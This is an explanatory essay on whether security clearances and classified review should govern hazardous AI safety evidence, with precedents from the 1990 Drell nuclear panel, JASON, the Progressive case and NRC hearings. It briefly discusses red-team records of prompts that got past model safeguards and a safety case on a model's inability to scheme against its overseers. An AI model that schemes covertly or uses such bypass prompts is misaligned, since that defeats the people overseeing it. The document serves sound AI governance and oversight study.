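# Security clearances and classified review of hazardous AI safety evidence

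## What makes safety evidence hazardous, and what a clearance is

In classified review of AI safety evidence, people with government security clearances check, under official secrecy, the tests that support a developer's claim that an AI model is safe. Governments already do this for some models and some risks, and researchers have proposed doing it for more. To show that a model cannot help anyone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or break into a computer network, a developer has to have the model attempt such tasks and keep a record. Wherever the model succeeds, the record is useful to an attacker. Publishing the record would therefore make it available to attackers, but withholding it leaves outsiders with only the developer's word that the model is safe.

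A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases, already common in aviation and nuclear power, to AI developers and their regulators. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how one would work for a weapons risk. In what the paper calls an inability argument, a red team (testers who try to make a system fail or do harm) first lists the ways a terrorist could use the model. The team then devises proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real work. One example is a set of questions related to bioweapon development, with 50% accuracy as the threshold for danger. The developer shows that the model falls short on these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on expert demonstrations to draw out any ability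 it has. The argument also requires that the fine-tuning worked, that the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

A developer may summarize all this by stating only that the model scored below the threshold. Readers can't tell from that whether the questions were closely related to making a weapon, or whether the developer put much effort into the fine-tuning. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that the reports developers publish with new models often omit basic details of method. They cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company converted a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This probably improved the test, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer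 documents it well.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper grades outside audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, they might independently reproduce the company's own capability tests, and to reproduce a virology test they would need its questions.

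Experience with a real safety case supports the same conclusion, though the case had nothing to do with weapons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) deals with Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against the people in charge of it. The reviewers say outsiders must be able to trace each conclusion back to its evidence, partly because people who write a safety case tend to notice what confirms it. They found that detail matters most where the case relies on proxy tasks, and in a CBRN case those details are what a developer is least willing to share.

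### The hazardous part of the file

Hazardous evidence here means safety evidence whose disclosure could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse: automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with other tools, such as a web search. Each method produces a different kind of document.

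Automated tests leave behind questions, answer keys and model answers, which developers already sort by danger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, divides its biological tests into a public set, a private set on dual-use skills (useful in both ordinary research and weapons work) and a private high-risk set that maps directly onto harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. McCaslin and colleagues made up an example that shows how much of a high-risk item must be removed before it can be published. The question asks for a protocol to enhance an unnamed trait of an unnamed pathogen. In the answer, black bars cover the gene, the modification, about 600 words of laboratory steps and about 450 words of containment procedure. A reader can judge from the remaining text how hard the question is, but not whether the answer is right.

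The answer key needs as much care as the model's answers. When a model fails the test, its bad advice is mostly harmless, but the key still contains the correct answers.

Uplift trials leave session logs, which show where untrained people got stuck and which of the model's answers helped them continue. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that the results of such trials are sensitive to who takes part and what resources they have, so a reviewer has good reason to want these logs. Red teaming leaves records of successful ways past the model's safeguards, and in cyber tests it can leave working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone's software. Anyone who has an exploit can run it without having to interpret it. An exploit becomes less dangerous as owners repair the flaw, just as a trick for getting past safeguards becomes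 less useful once the developer blocks it. Knowledge of how to modify a virus stays dangerous, which is one reason to doubt that a single secrecy rule could suit both cybersecurity and biology.

Sometimes even a test's conclusion is too hazardous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidelines from an association of AI developers, generally favour publishing high-level findings from biological tests, except when a finding confirms a specific new biological threat. Specialists call such a finding an attention hazard because an attacker can learn from it where to look, even though it contains no method.

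A more ordinary reason for secrecy is to keep tests valid. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* that leaked test questions can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. This applies as much to a test of school chemistry as to a test of nerve agents, so it justifies keeping questions private but not a background investigation of everyone who reads them.

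### How governments keep secrets

In the United States, the ordinary classification system rests on Executive Order 13526, which the president issued in 2009. Authorized officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They may classify information about weapons of mass destruction, among other subjects. But the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. If a company tests its own model for virology skills, using its own money and its own questions, officials cannot classify the results unless the government first acquires some ownership or control of them.

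Nuclear weapons information is classified under a different rule. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress kept a separate category, Restricted Data, for the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, until officials declassify it, a doctrine usually called "born secret". In 1979 the government relied on this doctrine to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, whose author had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled how far the doctrine goes.

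A language model that correctly assembles nuclear weapon details from public texts raises the same puzzle. On a literal reading of the Act, an uncleared employee could generate Restricted Data by typing the right prompt. An equally dangerous answer about a virus would have no special legal status.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Candidates can't apply on their own and must be sponsored by an agency or a contractor working for one. Investigators then check criminal record, debts, foreign ties and other matters, which can take months. Few foreign nationals are eligible for this process. Most US agencies name their clearances after the three levels of classification, but the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants two of its own, called Q and L.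 A Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while an L clearance is limited to Confidential for Restricted Data and Secret for other classified information.

Even the right clearance is not enough to see a file. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning a task that requires the information, so a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance for cyber work is not entitled to read a biological file. The holder must read the file in a secure facility, a room or network accredited for classified work and often called a SCIF, and cannot bring a phone in or take notes out.

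Controlled unclassified information, such as some export-controlled technical data, ranks below classified information, but government rules still restrict it. A reader needs a lawful government purpose to see it, but not a clearance. Like ordinary classification, this category covers information that the government holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf, and does not cover a company's private papers. Britain classifies official information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and requires a Security Check for regular work with SECRET material and Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET.

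### Four strengths of the proposal

Proposals for guarding hazardous AI evidence differ in how much they borrow from the clearance system. The weakest borrows nothing and relies on a confidentiality contract between the developer and an outside reviewer, here called a contract-bound reviewer. Brundage and colleagues describe contracts under which the developer may show its most sensitive papers to only part of the audit team, on its own premises or on monitored machines, with liability for breaches and professional sanctions. They take the model from company mergers, in which "clean teams" read a rival's secrets and stay out of decisions where those secrets would create a conflict. Reviewers still pose a risk, and damages are a poor remedy once a dangerous protocol is on the internet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) mentions documented security incidents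 that third parties caused in other industries, but also notes that private firms routinely carry out security reviews in industries with the highest security needs.

A stronger version adds a background check but leaves the documents unclassified. In American biology laboratories, people who handle pathogens on the federal list of select agents must already pass an FBI risk assessment, but they don't receive a clearance for passing it. Under a similar system for AI, the government would vet the reviewers, but the developer would still own the documents and no classification officer would decide what the reviewers could publish.

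The third strength is a clearance for selected reviewers. Most of the safety case stays open to anyone the developer admits, and a few cleared reviewers read the hazardous parts and vouch for them. At full strength, the whole review moves inside a classified setting. Cleared staff write the questions, run the model in a secure facility and classify the results, and the public receives an unclassified summary of the review, or perhaps only a verdict.

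In the academic literature, Stein and colleagues explicitly call for security clearances for some AI audits. They compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and found that public bodies have a larger role where the potential harm is great and the information sensitive. For AI, they suggest that private firms could do much of the black-box auditing, which involves only sending prompts and reading replies. White-box audits examine a model's internals, and grey-box audits have partial access to them. For these, they recommend that a public body be directly involved where the risks are critical. Because such audits may expose routes to misuse, they recommend that policymakers adopt "safeguards such as the requirement to obtain security clearances" for audits of highly capable models. They make this recommendation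 in one clause near the end of a long paper and do not specify the level of clearance or who would pay for it.

Later writers have sometimes made Stein and colleagues' view sound firmer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports them as saying that public auditors with appropriate clearances should evaluate critical risks. The review also cautions that government institutes may be able to do work that requires clearance and deep access only on models from their own jurisdiction, a difficulty that Stein and colleagues had left aside.

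In describing their levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues mention clearances once, at the highest level, where auditors should be able to catch a well-resourced company that is trying to deceive them. They write that such audits "may require" clearances and are infeasible today. For the levels they want now, they rely on contracts and controlled rooms.

Two related papers do not belong on the list. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would put the burden of proof on developers and, for example, have them show regulators that certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons stay below 1 in 100,000. Meeting that standard would surely involve giving regulators hazardous evidence, but the paper proposes neither clearances nor classified review, and its section on security concerns theft of the model itself. The second paper, by Clymer and colleagues, makes recommendations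 to institutions that lean towards openness, if anything. They want outside experts to write a "risk case" against each safety case, and they cite as a model the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where members of the public can often take part and the discussion goes on the public record unless it touches sensitive intellectual property. The scholarly case for clearances is therefore thin, and most of what anyone can learn about them comes from government practice.

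Two methods could reduce the number of people who need to see sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit such details from its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then publicly attests to them. This works at any of the four strengths. The second method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined placed a model and a set of biology questions together in an enclave. The evaluator could not access the model, and the developer could not access the questions. Both were in fact small and public (the model was GPT-2, from 2019), and the run took under two hours after setup. An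 enclave suits tests that a machine can mark, but anyone who doubts the marking has to read the answers, so someone must still be trusted with them.

### An invented file of ten documents

In this invented example, a developer claims that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous virology, and that its safeguards would stop the model from helping experts. The developer's safety case rests on ten documents.

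| Document | What release would give an attacker | What secrecy would cost a reviewer | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat description and pass marks, no pathogen named | Very little | Any way of judging whether the tests fit the danger | Publish |
| 2. Test design: 400 questions, their format, their writers' qualifications | Nothing of use | A first check on quality | Publish |
| 3. The 400 questions with answer key | Expert solutions to hard steps | Any check that the questions are relevant and the key correct | Restrict |
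| 4. The model's full answers | Usable advice wherever the model was right | Any check on the marking | Restrict |
| 5. Scores, margins of error, human comparison scores | A hint about which model to try | The central result | Publish |
| 6. Expert demonstrations used for fine-tuning | Material to train another model for the same purpose | Any way to tell real inability from a weak attempt to draw ability out | Restrict |
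| 7. Uplift trial: design and statistics for 60 volunteers | Little | The basis for the claim about novices | Publish |
| 8. Uplift trial: session logs | A guide to where novices fail and what helps | Any check that both groups had a fair chance | Restrict |
| 9. Prompts that got past the safeguards | A way in, until the developer blocks it | Any check that the repair covers more than the listed prompts | Restrict until repaired and retested |
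| 10. A staff virologist's memo on a route the tests miss | The route | The best criticism of the whole case | Publish that it exists and its general ground; restrict the route |

Four documents can be published immediately. With these alone, an outside statistician could discover that 60 volunteers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the model. But the restricted documents are the ones that could contain flaws serious enough to invalidate the safety case. If the answer key contains errors or the fine-tuning data were poor, the published scores would look just as reassuring.

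The balance depends on the result. If the model had failed nearly every question, document 4 would be mostly wrong advice, and the developer could release much of it with the questions removed. As models improve, developers have to argue that their safeguards hold rather than that the model is incapable. Documents 4 and 9 then become more dangerous and more important to check.

A clearance would add little protection to this file. The developer wrote the questions and ran the tests itself, so in the United States none of the ten documents is classified. The developer could still insist on reviewers who happen to hold clearances, but it would learn only that they once passed a background check. Their duty to keep the material confidential would come from the contract. If a government laboratory had supplied classified questions instead, documents 3 and 4 would probably be classified from the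 start. Officials would decide whether the scores in document 5 could appear, and the developer's own scientists might need clearances to read their model's answers.

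## Nuclear weapons safety: cleared outsiders and the 1990 Drell panel

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for secret safety review, because much of what a reviewer needs to know is classified. In June 1990 the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives asked three physicists with clearances to check the safety of the American arsenal. Sidney Drell, of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, chaired the panel. John Foster was a former director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs warheads, and Charles Townes, of the University of California, Berkeley, had advised the Reagan administration on strategic weapons. None of them was responsible for the weapons under review, but all three had spent years advising the government or running part of its weapons programme.

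The committee acted after a series of embarrassing disclosures. Frank von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* recounts that the issue became public that spring, when the weapons laboratories recommended two urgent changes. They wanted the Air Force to stop loading the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, onto bombers that stood ready beside runways, and they wanted nuclear artillery shells in Europe modified. In May, Energy Department officials admitted to the Senate that several types of warhead had faults that could make them burst open and scatter radioactive debris. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that the officials insisted all the weapons were now safe, but that testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut this claim.

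The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), reprints the letter that set up the review. The committee let the physicists decide what they needed to see, and the Energy Secretary promised his department's full cooperation. The physicists attended formal briefings by officials, visited a Trident submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, and read two earlier reviews from 1985 and 1988. They also learned of new computer simulations of warhead accidents. Until about three years earlier, the laboratories could run such simulations only in two dimensions. The first three-dimensional results showed that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed.

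### The faults

Since 1968 the Pentagon had set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components would set off a warhead could be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a crash, the limit was one in a million. A chemical explosive surrounds the plutonium core and compresses it to start the nuclear reaction. If this explosive went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT could also be no more than one in a million.

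In 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a safety system to keep stray electricity from arming a warhead. Barriers isolate the parts that fire the warhead, and power can pass them only through two switches called strong links. One switch closes when an operator enters a code, and the other when it detects the motion of a real flight. Based on tests, the engineers were confident that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million. This calculation would not hold in a fire that defeated both switches in the same way, so the system also has a weak link. The warhead cannot fire without this part, which breaks at a lower temperature than the switches do. At the start of 1990, only about half of the stockpile had the system.

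Even fewer warheads, only a quarter of the stockpile, had insensitive high explosive, the safer kind. Conventional high explosive may detonate if it hits something at roughly 100 miles an hour, while insensitive high explosive withstands impacts at up to about 1,200. If the explosive in a typical warhead detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium dust fine enough to inhale. A fire without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometre. Insensitive explosive holds only two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead that uses it must be larger and heavier.

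The Navy's new submarine missile, the Trident II, showed what the military stood to lose by choosing the safer explosive. It could carry eight W88 warheads, all with conventional explosive. Its designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor to fit the missile into a submarine, and the motor's propellant could itself detonate. The Navy also loaded its missiles with the warheads already attached. The panel feared that an accident during loading might set off the motor and drive fragments into the sides of the warheads, hitting the explosive at several points at once. This might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion, and the safety limit for detonation at one point did not cover detonation at several.

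When officials chose the explosive in 1983, they judged that an insensitive one would add almost no safety because crews handled the missiles in isolated places. Using it would have meant somewhat smaller yields, perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. Without calling the W88 unsafe, the panel said that the data for a credible analysis did not exist and that the government should use a pause in production to decide whether to redesign the missile.

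The panel was blunter about the SRAM-A, a missile whose warhead lacked the modern electrical system. Since 1974, experts had raised concerns about what would happen if a loaded bomber caught fire during an engine-start drill or if another aircraft crashed into it near the runway. Many of the missiles still stayed on alert until 1990. According to the report, the Air Force took them off alert bombers "following public disclosure of the safety concern".

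### What the panel recommended and what the public could read

The panel's main complaint about the review process was conflict of interest. Two existing committees examined the safety of each weapon, but the armed service that would use the weapon always chaired both, and most members reported to that service. The panel recommended red teams for every weapon system, run jointly by the Defense and Energy Departments, with no members from the team that had developed the weapon. A red team that could not settle a dispute with the designers could take it as far as the two secretaries. Above the red teams, the panel wanted a small committee of experienced civilians and retired officers, similar to one in Britain, that would report directly to the secretaries. It also wanted officials to require designers to show that a system was safe, and to stop accepting a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe".

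The panel recommended the modern electrical system for every weapon in the stockpile, and also insensitive explosive and fire-resistant plutonium cores for bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft. The physicists admitted that nobody could confirm by measurement that a risk was as low as one in a million for every possible accident. They thought engineers should instead find the largest dangers and design them out, for example by keeping the plutonium apart from the explosive until someone armed the weapon.

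Congress published most of the report in December 1990. The published version included the numerical limits, the physics of the two explosives, the share of the stockpile with each safety feature, and the arguments over the Trident II. It also disclosed that most weapons in the stockpile fell short of modern criteria. The chapter that judged the weapons one by one stayed classified as Restricted Data, as did extracts from the earlier reviews, so outsiders could check the panel's reasoning about explosives but not its verdict on a particular weapon.

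A second expert's assessment made the public part of the panel's report more useful. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, had assessed the weapons' safety that September for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman wanted to know how many nuclear tests the safety work would require. The journal *Science & Global Security* printed an extract from the panel's report, Drell, Foster and Townes' *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), together with Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. Kidder described the weapons' safety record as "remarkably good". Von Hippel compared the two documents and found little disagreement about the existing faults. Kidder and the panel disagreed about whether the country needed entirely new warhead designs. Kidder warned that new designs would require a very large number of nuclear tests and would harm arms control, a consequence the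 panel had not discussed.

Von Hippel also noticed that the panel hinted in its public text that some warheads failed the one-point limit, while Kidder indicated in his that the problem was with artillery shells. Neither document revealed a design, but readers learned more from the two together than from the panel's alone. This is both a benefit and a risk for anyone who writes public summaries of secret reviews.

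It is hard to say how much the panel changed. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced the SRAM-A decision on 8 June 1990, months before the report appeared, and the Navy deployed the W88 with its conventional explosive. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s review of the arsenal, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely through the retirement of older weapons. The end of the Cold War would have led to many of those retirements anyway.

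### Sixteen years of warnings from Sandia

Others had found most of these faults before the panel did. Robert Peurifoy, who worked as an engineer at Sandia for 39 years according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, became the laboratory's director of weapon development in 1973 and began a safety review of the whole stockpile. In April 1974 he and his colleague Glenn Fowler briefed Major General Ernest Graves, a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor. Graves took no action. Five months later they put their concerns on record in a letter to him. They wanted the government to refit older weapons or retire them.

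*Reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, a case study of the dispute, gives a timeline of what followed. Sandia staff briefed more than 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, the kind of accident the engineers had described. A special panel under Gordon Moe reported to the Energy Department in 1988, and the next year Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the Energy Secretary. The *Washington Post* exposed the problems in 1990, and Cheney then removed the SRAM-A from alert, sixteen years after the first briefing.

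The strongest evidence that secrecy contributed to the delay is that the Air Force moved the missiles only after the public learned the facts from newspapers, though those facts had been available inside the government for years. The physicists on the Drell panel, who had no obvious reason to flatter the press, connected the move to the news coverage. Secrecy also covered more than it needed to. People could understand that old warheads stood beside busy runways, and that a fire might set them off, without knowing how to build a warhead.

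There is a good case that secrecy was not the main obstacle to safety repairs. More than 5,000 people heard the briefings, including those who could act on the warnings. The House Armed Services Committee's report describes more ordinary obstacles. Refitting old warheads competed for money with building new ones, which had priority. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant, or filled only temporarily, for more than three years. Sandia could not force the services to change their weapons, and officers had military reasons to keep them ready. Some repairs did happen quickly inside the classified system. The panel praised the rapid modification of the artillery shells, although that problem had also become public. The Air Force had a safety study of the SRAM-A under way after Moe's report, so the missile might have come off alert without the *Post*'s coverage, though later.

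Disclosure also carried risks, since publishing a weapon's weakness before anyone has fixed it may help a saboteur. The laboratories also had their own interest in discussing warhead safety. According to von Hippel, it became their leading argument during 1990 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. On balance, secrecy probably lengthened the delay without being its main cause. It excluded voters, most legislators and independent scientists, who might have put pressure on officials to act.

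### JASON, a standing pool of cleared academics

Congress assembled the Drell panel for one task, whereas JASON, an advisory group to which Drell belonged, keeps academics cleared and available year after year. SNAC's archival profile *JASON Defense Advisory Group* describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, most of them university professors. They spend part of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from government agencies. A steering committee of JASON members decides who joins. Reuters' *Inside a Trump-era purge of military scientists at a legendary think tank* (2019) reported that the members hold top-secret clearances, and that over 60 years they had won 11 Nobel prizes and carried out hundreds of studies.

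When a crisis begins, members of JASON can start work without waiting for a background investigation. They also earn a living elsewhere, so an unwelcome report doesn't threaten their main jobs. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, calls the group the world's most independent defence science advisers. In 1967, for example, members grew alarmed at talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and wrote a secret report arguing against their use, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. The public did not see the report for more than three decades.

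Most JASON reports are classified, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call* says they often come with unclassified summaries, which outside experts use to criticize weapons programmes. JASON has studied, for example, how long the plutonium cores of warheads last. Where no adequate summary exists, outsiders may have to request the report under freedom-of-information law. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons* describes one such request, which led to the release of a 2011 study of weapons physics with passages removed.

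But JASON depends on its clients for money. The Nautilus Institute records that a Defense Department agency cut its ties with the group in 2002 in a dispute over who would choose its members. In 2019 the Pentagon again tried to end JASON's funding. Congress intervened, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department in charge of warheads, renewed the contract. JASON survived because it had more than one client and support in Congress. A new pool of cleared AI reviewers with a single sponsor would lack both protections.

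Suitable reviewers also come from a narrow pool. After Congress ordered another outside review of the stockpile in 1999, Foster chaired it, and its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) were willing to be critical, and complained of a disturbing gap between the nation's stockpile policy and what officials did about it. But they had all made their careers in the system they were reviewing. A panel of a profession's most respected members is poorly placed to notice a mistaken assumption that the whole profession shares.

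### Secrets that private people work out for themselves

In all these cases the government produced the secrets. In the *Progressive* case, the government applied Restricted Data law to people who had never had access to such data. In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent freelance writer Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article to the Energy Department and asked officials to verify the technical details. They replied that much of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those portions, but the editors refused and announced that they would publish.

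The government argued in court that it could classify even public information if someone had compiled it in a dangerous way. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from a magazine article. But he found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, and that it might let a medium-sized country skip years of failed attempts. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would do repairable damage to a free press, while a wrong ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreparable.

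Before issuing the order, Warren proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives, chaired by a respected lawyer or retired judge. The members would receive clearances and try to settle the deletions within ten days. The parties did not take up the offer. The defendants also declined clearances because the required secrecy agreements would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed hearings but could not tell their clients what they had heard. A cleared expert hired to examine a secret file may likewise be unable to tell the client what it contains.

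The limits of the law soon became clear. Two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years, after officials declassified them by mistake. One contained all three concepts the government wanted to protect. Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, of June 1979, still kept the injunction in place because he did not think an accident had put the information in the public domain. An article in a Madison, Wisconsin newspaper finally made the government give up. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had mentioned at least one of the concepts, and the government had not tried to stop any of them.

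Day's request for fact-checking has a close parallel in AI testing. A developer that wants to know whether its model can describe a nuclear weapon needs people with clearances to mark the answers, because no one else can do so reliably. Marking an answer correct confirms what was only a guess, so the marked answer is more sensitive than the original. Anthropic avoided part of the problem by letting government specialists test its model in a classified environment.

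It is less certain whether similar controls could apply to biology or cyber weapons. In a 1979 brief that Warren cited, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict. No such statute covers biology. Warren wrote that the harm in this case would have justified the injunction even without a statute, but no higher court has endorsed that view, and a company could not plan its publications around it.

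### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Drell panel could do its work because the government owned nearly everything involved. It had paid for the weapons, trained or employed most of the people who understood them, and controlled the records. When Congress wanted answers, the Energy Secretary could provide access to the files, and when Cheney decided that a missile was too risky, he could order it removed from the bombers. An AI developer, by contrast, owns its model and test results and employs many of the relevant experts. A top-secret clearance does not give a physicist the right to enter the developer's offices, and a damning review would not by itself stop the model's release. Both the access and the power to stop a release would have to come from the developer's agreement or from a law.

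The panel also had agreed limits to judge a weapon against, even if nobody could prove that a weapon met them. In the AI safety cases written so far, the developer usually proposes its own threshold, so a reviewer must first ask whether the threshold is any good. Reviewers can answer that without secret information, so there is little reason to limit this work to people with clearances.

The panel took about six months, which was workable because a warhead stays in service for decades and the design decisions on the W88 were already seven years old. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model in less than six months. JASON usually answers questions over a summer, which would suit a study of test methods better than a decision on whether to release a particular model.

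Limiting reviews to cleared people would also exclude much more of the available expertise in AI than it did in nuclear weapons safety. Few people outside the classified world knew enough about warhead design to improve on the panel's verdict, though von Hippel showed that an outsider could still test the argument. In AI, many people who know how to draw hidden abilities out of a language model work in companies and universities and have never held a clearance. Biology tests require virologists as well.

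The panel's findings about conflict of interest apply to AI with little change. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept a weak test, just as a military service that wanted longer range had a reason to accept a less safe explosive. Keeping developers off the red team, and letting the red team take concerns to people above the developers, would help whether or not anyone held a clearance.

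In the Sandia dispute, Peurifoy could eventually take his warnings to a senator entitled to hear them. A cleared AI reviewer whose objections go unanswered would need a similar route to a legislature or regulator. A reviewer bound by contract may have no such route unless the contract provides one.

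## Reactor licensing: opponents who may see protected evidence

People who oppose a civil nuclear plant in the United States can object through a legal process, even where some of the evidence is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and storage sites for used fuel. A handful of commissioners run it, and technical staff review each application. Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licence may affect can request a hearing. A licensing board, usually of three judges, hears the dispute. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court.

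The applicant has the burden of proving that its plant meets the rules, but opponents must first show that they have a stake in the outcome and file at least one "contention", a specific objection that the board agrees to hear. This is difficult when the document they want to criticize is secret. They need to read it to write a good objection, but they may have to explain why they need it before they can read it.

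### Safeguards Information

Most of the secrets in these hearings are unclassified. Section 147 of the Act lets the NRC protect Safeguards Information, which concerns the defence of nuclear sites and materials against theft and sabotage. Under the NRC's regulation, the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, this includes a plant's security plan, the layout of its alarms, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also includes the details of the "design basis threat", the attack that guards must be able to defeat. Engineering studies of a particular site qualify if their release would make sabotage significantly more likely. Inspectors must withhold information about any weakness that the operator has not yet repaired. After the repair, officials can consider releasing it, but they must first weigh the effect on plants with similar defences.

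Unlike controlled unclassified information, Safeguards Information includes documents that a power company wrote for itself, and carries civil and criminal penalties for anyone who discloses it. This is a useful precedent for an AI developer's own test results, because it shows that Congress can protect dangerous documents in private hands without classifying them.

A person can read Safeguards Information without a security clearance, but must have a need to know and pass both a background check for trustworthiness and an FBI check of criminal records, which Congress extended to more people in 2005. In a hearing, the NRC staff decide whether an opponent has a need to know if they hold the document. Otherwise, the organization that created it decides. The board or judge in charge of the case, called the presiding officer, settles disputes and can then issue a protective order that sets the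 conditions for reading the document. Readers sign non-disclosure affidavits. Anyone who holds the documents must lock them away when they are unattended, and can work on them only on a computer that outsiders cannot reach through a network.

### Classified evidence in a hearing

A separate part of the NRC's rules, Subpart I, covers Restricted Data and other classified evidence. Its stated aim is to protect secrets "with minimum impairment of procedural rights" (eCFR, *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*, 1976).

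All parties must avoid using classified evidence where practicable. A party that cannot avoid it files an unclassified notice stating the evidence's subject, classification level and relevance to the case. If an opponent lacks the right clearance, the presiding officer may change the order of the hearing or suspend it, normally for no more than 100 days, while investigators carry out the clearance checks. The NRC considers clearances for the opponent, its lawyer and anyone else the opponent needs to prepare its case. The NRC charges for these clearances and cancels them when the case ends.

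Whoever introduces a classified document must also write an unclassified statement of its contents, as accurate and complete as possible. The other parties can suggest changes. The presiding officer then decides whether the statement could replace the document without harming anyone's case, and if so removes the document from the record. If a classified document has to stay in the record and an opponent has had no chance to read it, the presiding officer must take that into account when deciding how much weight to give it.

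AI testing could borrow both ideas. Outsiders cannot compare an AI developer's public summary with the full record, but in reactor licensing, Subpart I has a judge make this kind of comparison after hearing from the other side. The rule on weight also gives a party with secret evidence a reason to let an opponent see it, since evidence that nobody could challenge may count for less.

The access rules have large exceptions, however. The NRC may grant access only if it finds that doing so would not harm national defence and security. If another agency supplied the information, that agency can veto its release. And when a presiding officer orders the release of a classified document, the NRC staff can put the order on hold by appealing to the commissioners, who then decide.

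### Catawba: what an opponent needs to know

A dispute over the Catawba plant in South Carolina shows how the need-to-know test works on opponents who already hold clearances. In February 2003 Duke Energy asked permission to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium from the weapons programme. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League opposed the plan. Its lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, Edwin Lyman, held clearances above the level they needed. Duke itself asked for a protective order, and Curran and Lyman read its plan for guarding the new fuel.

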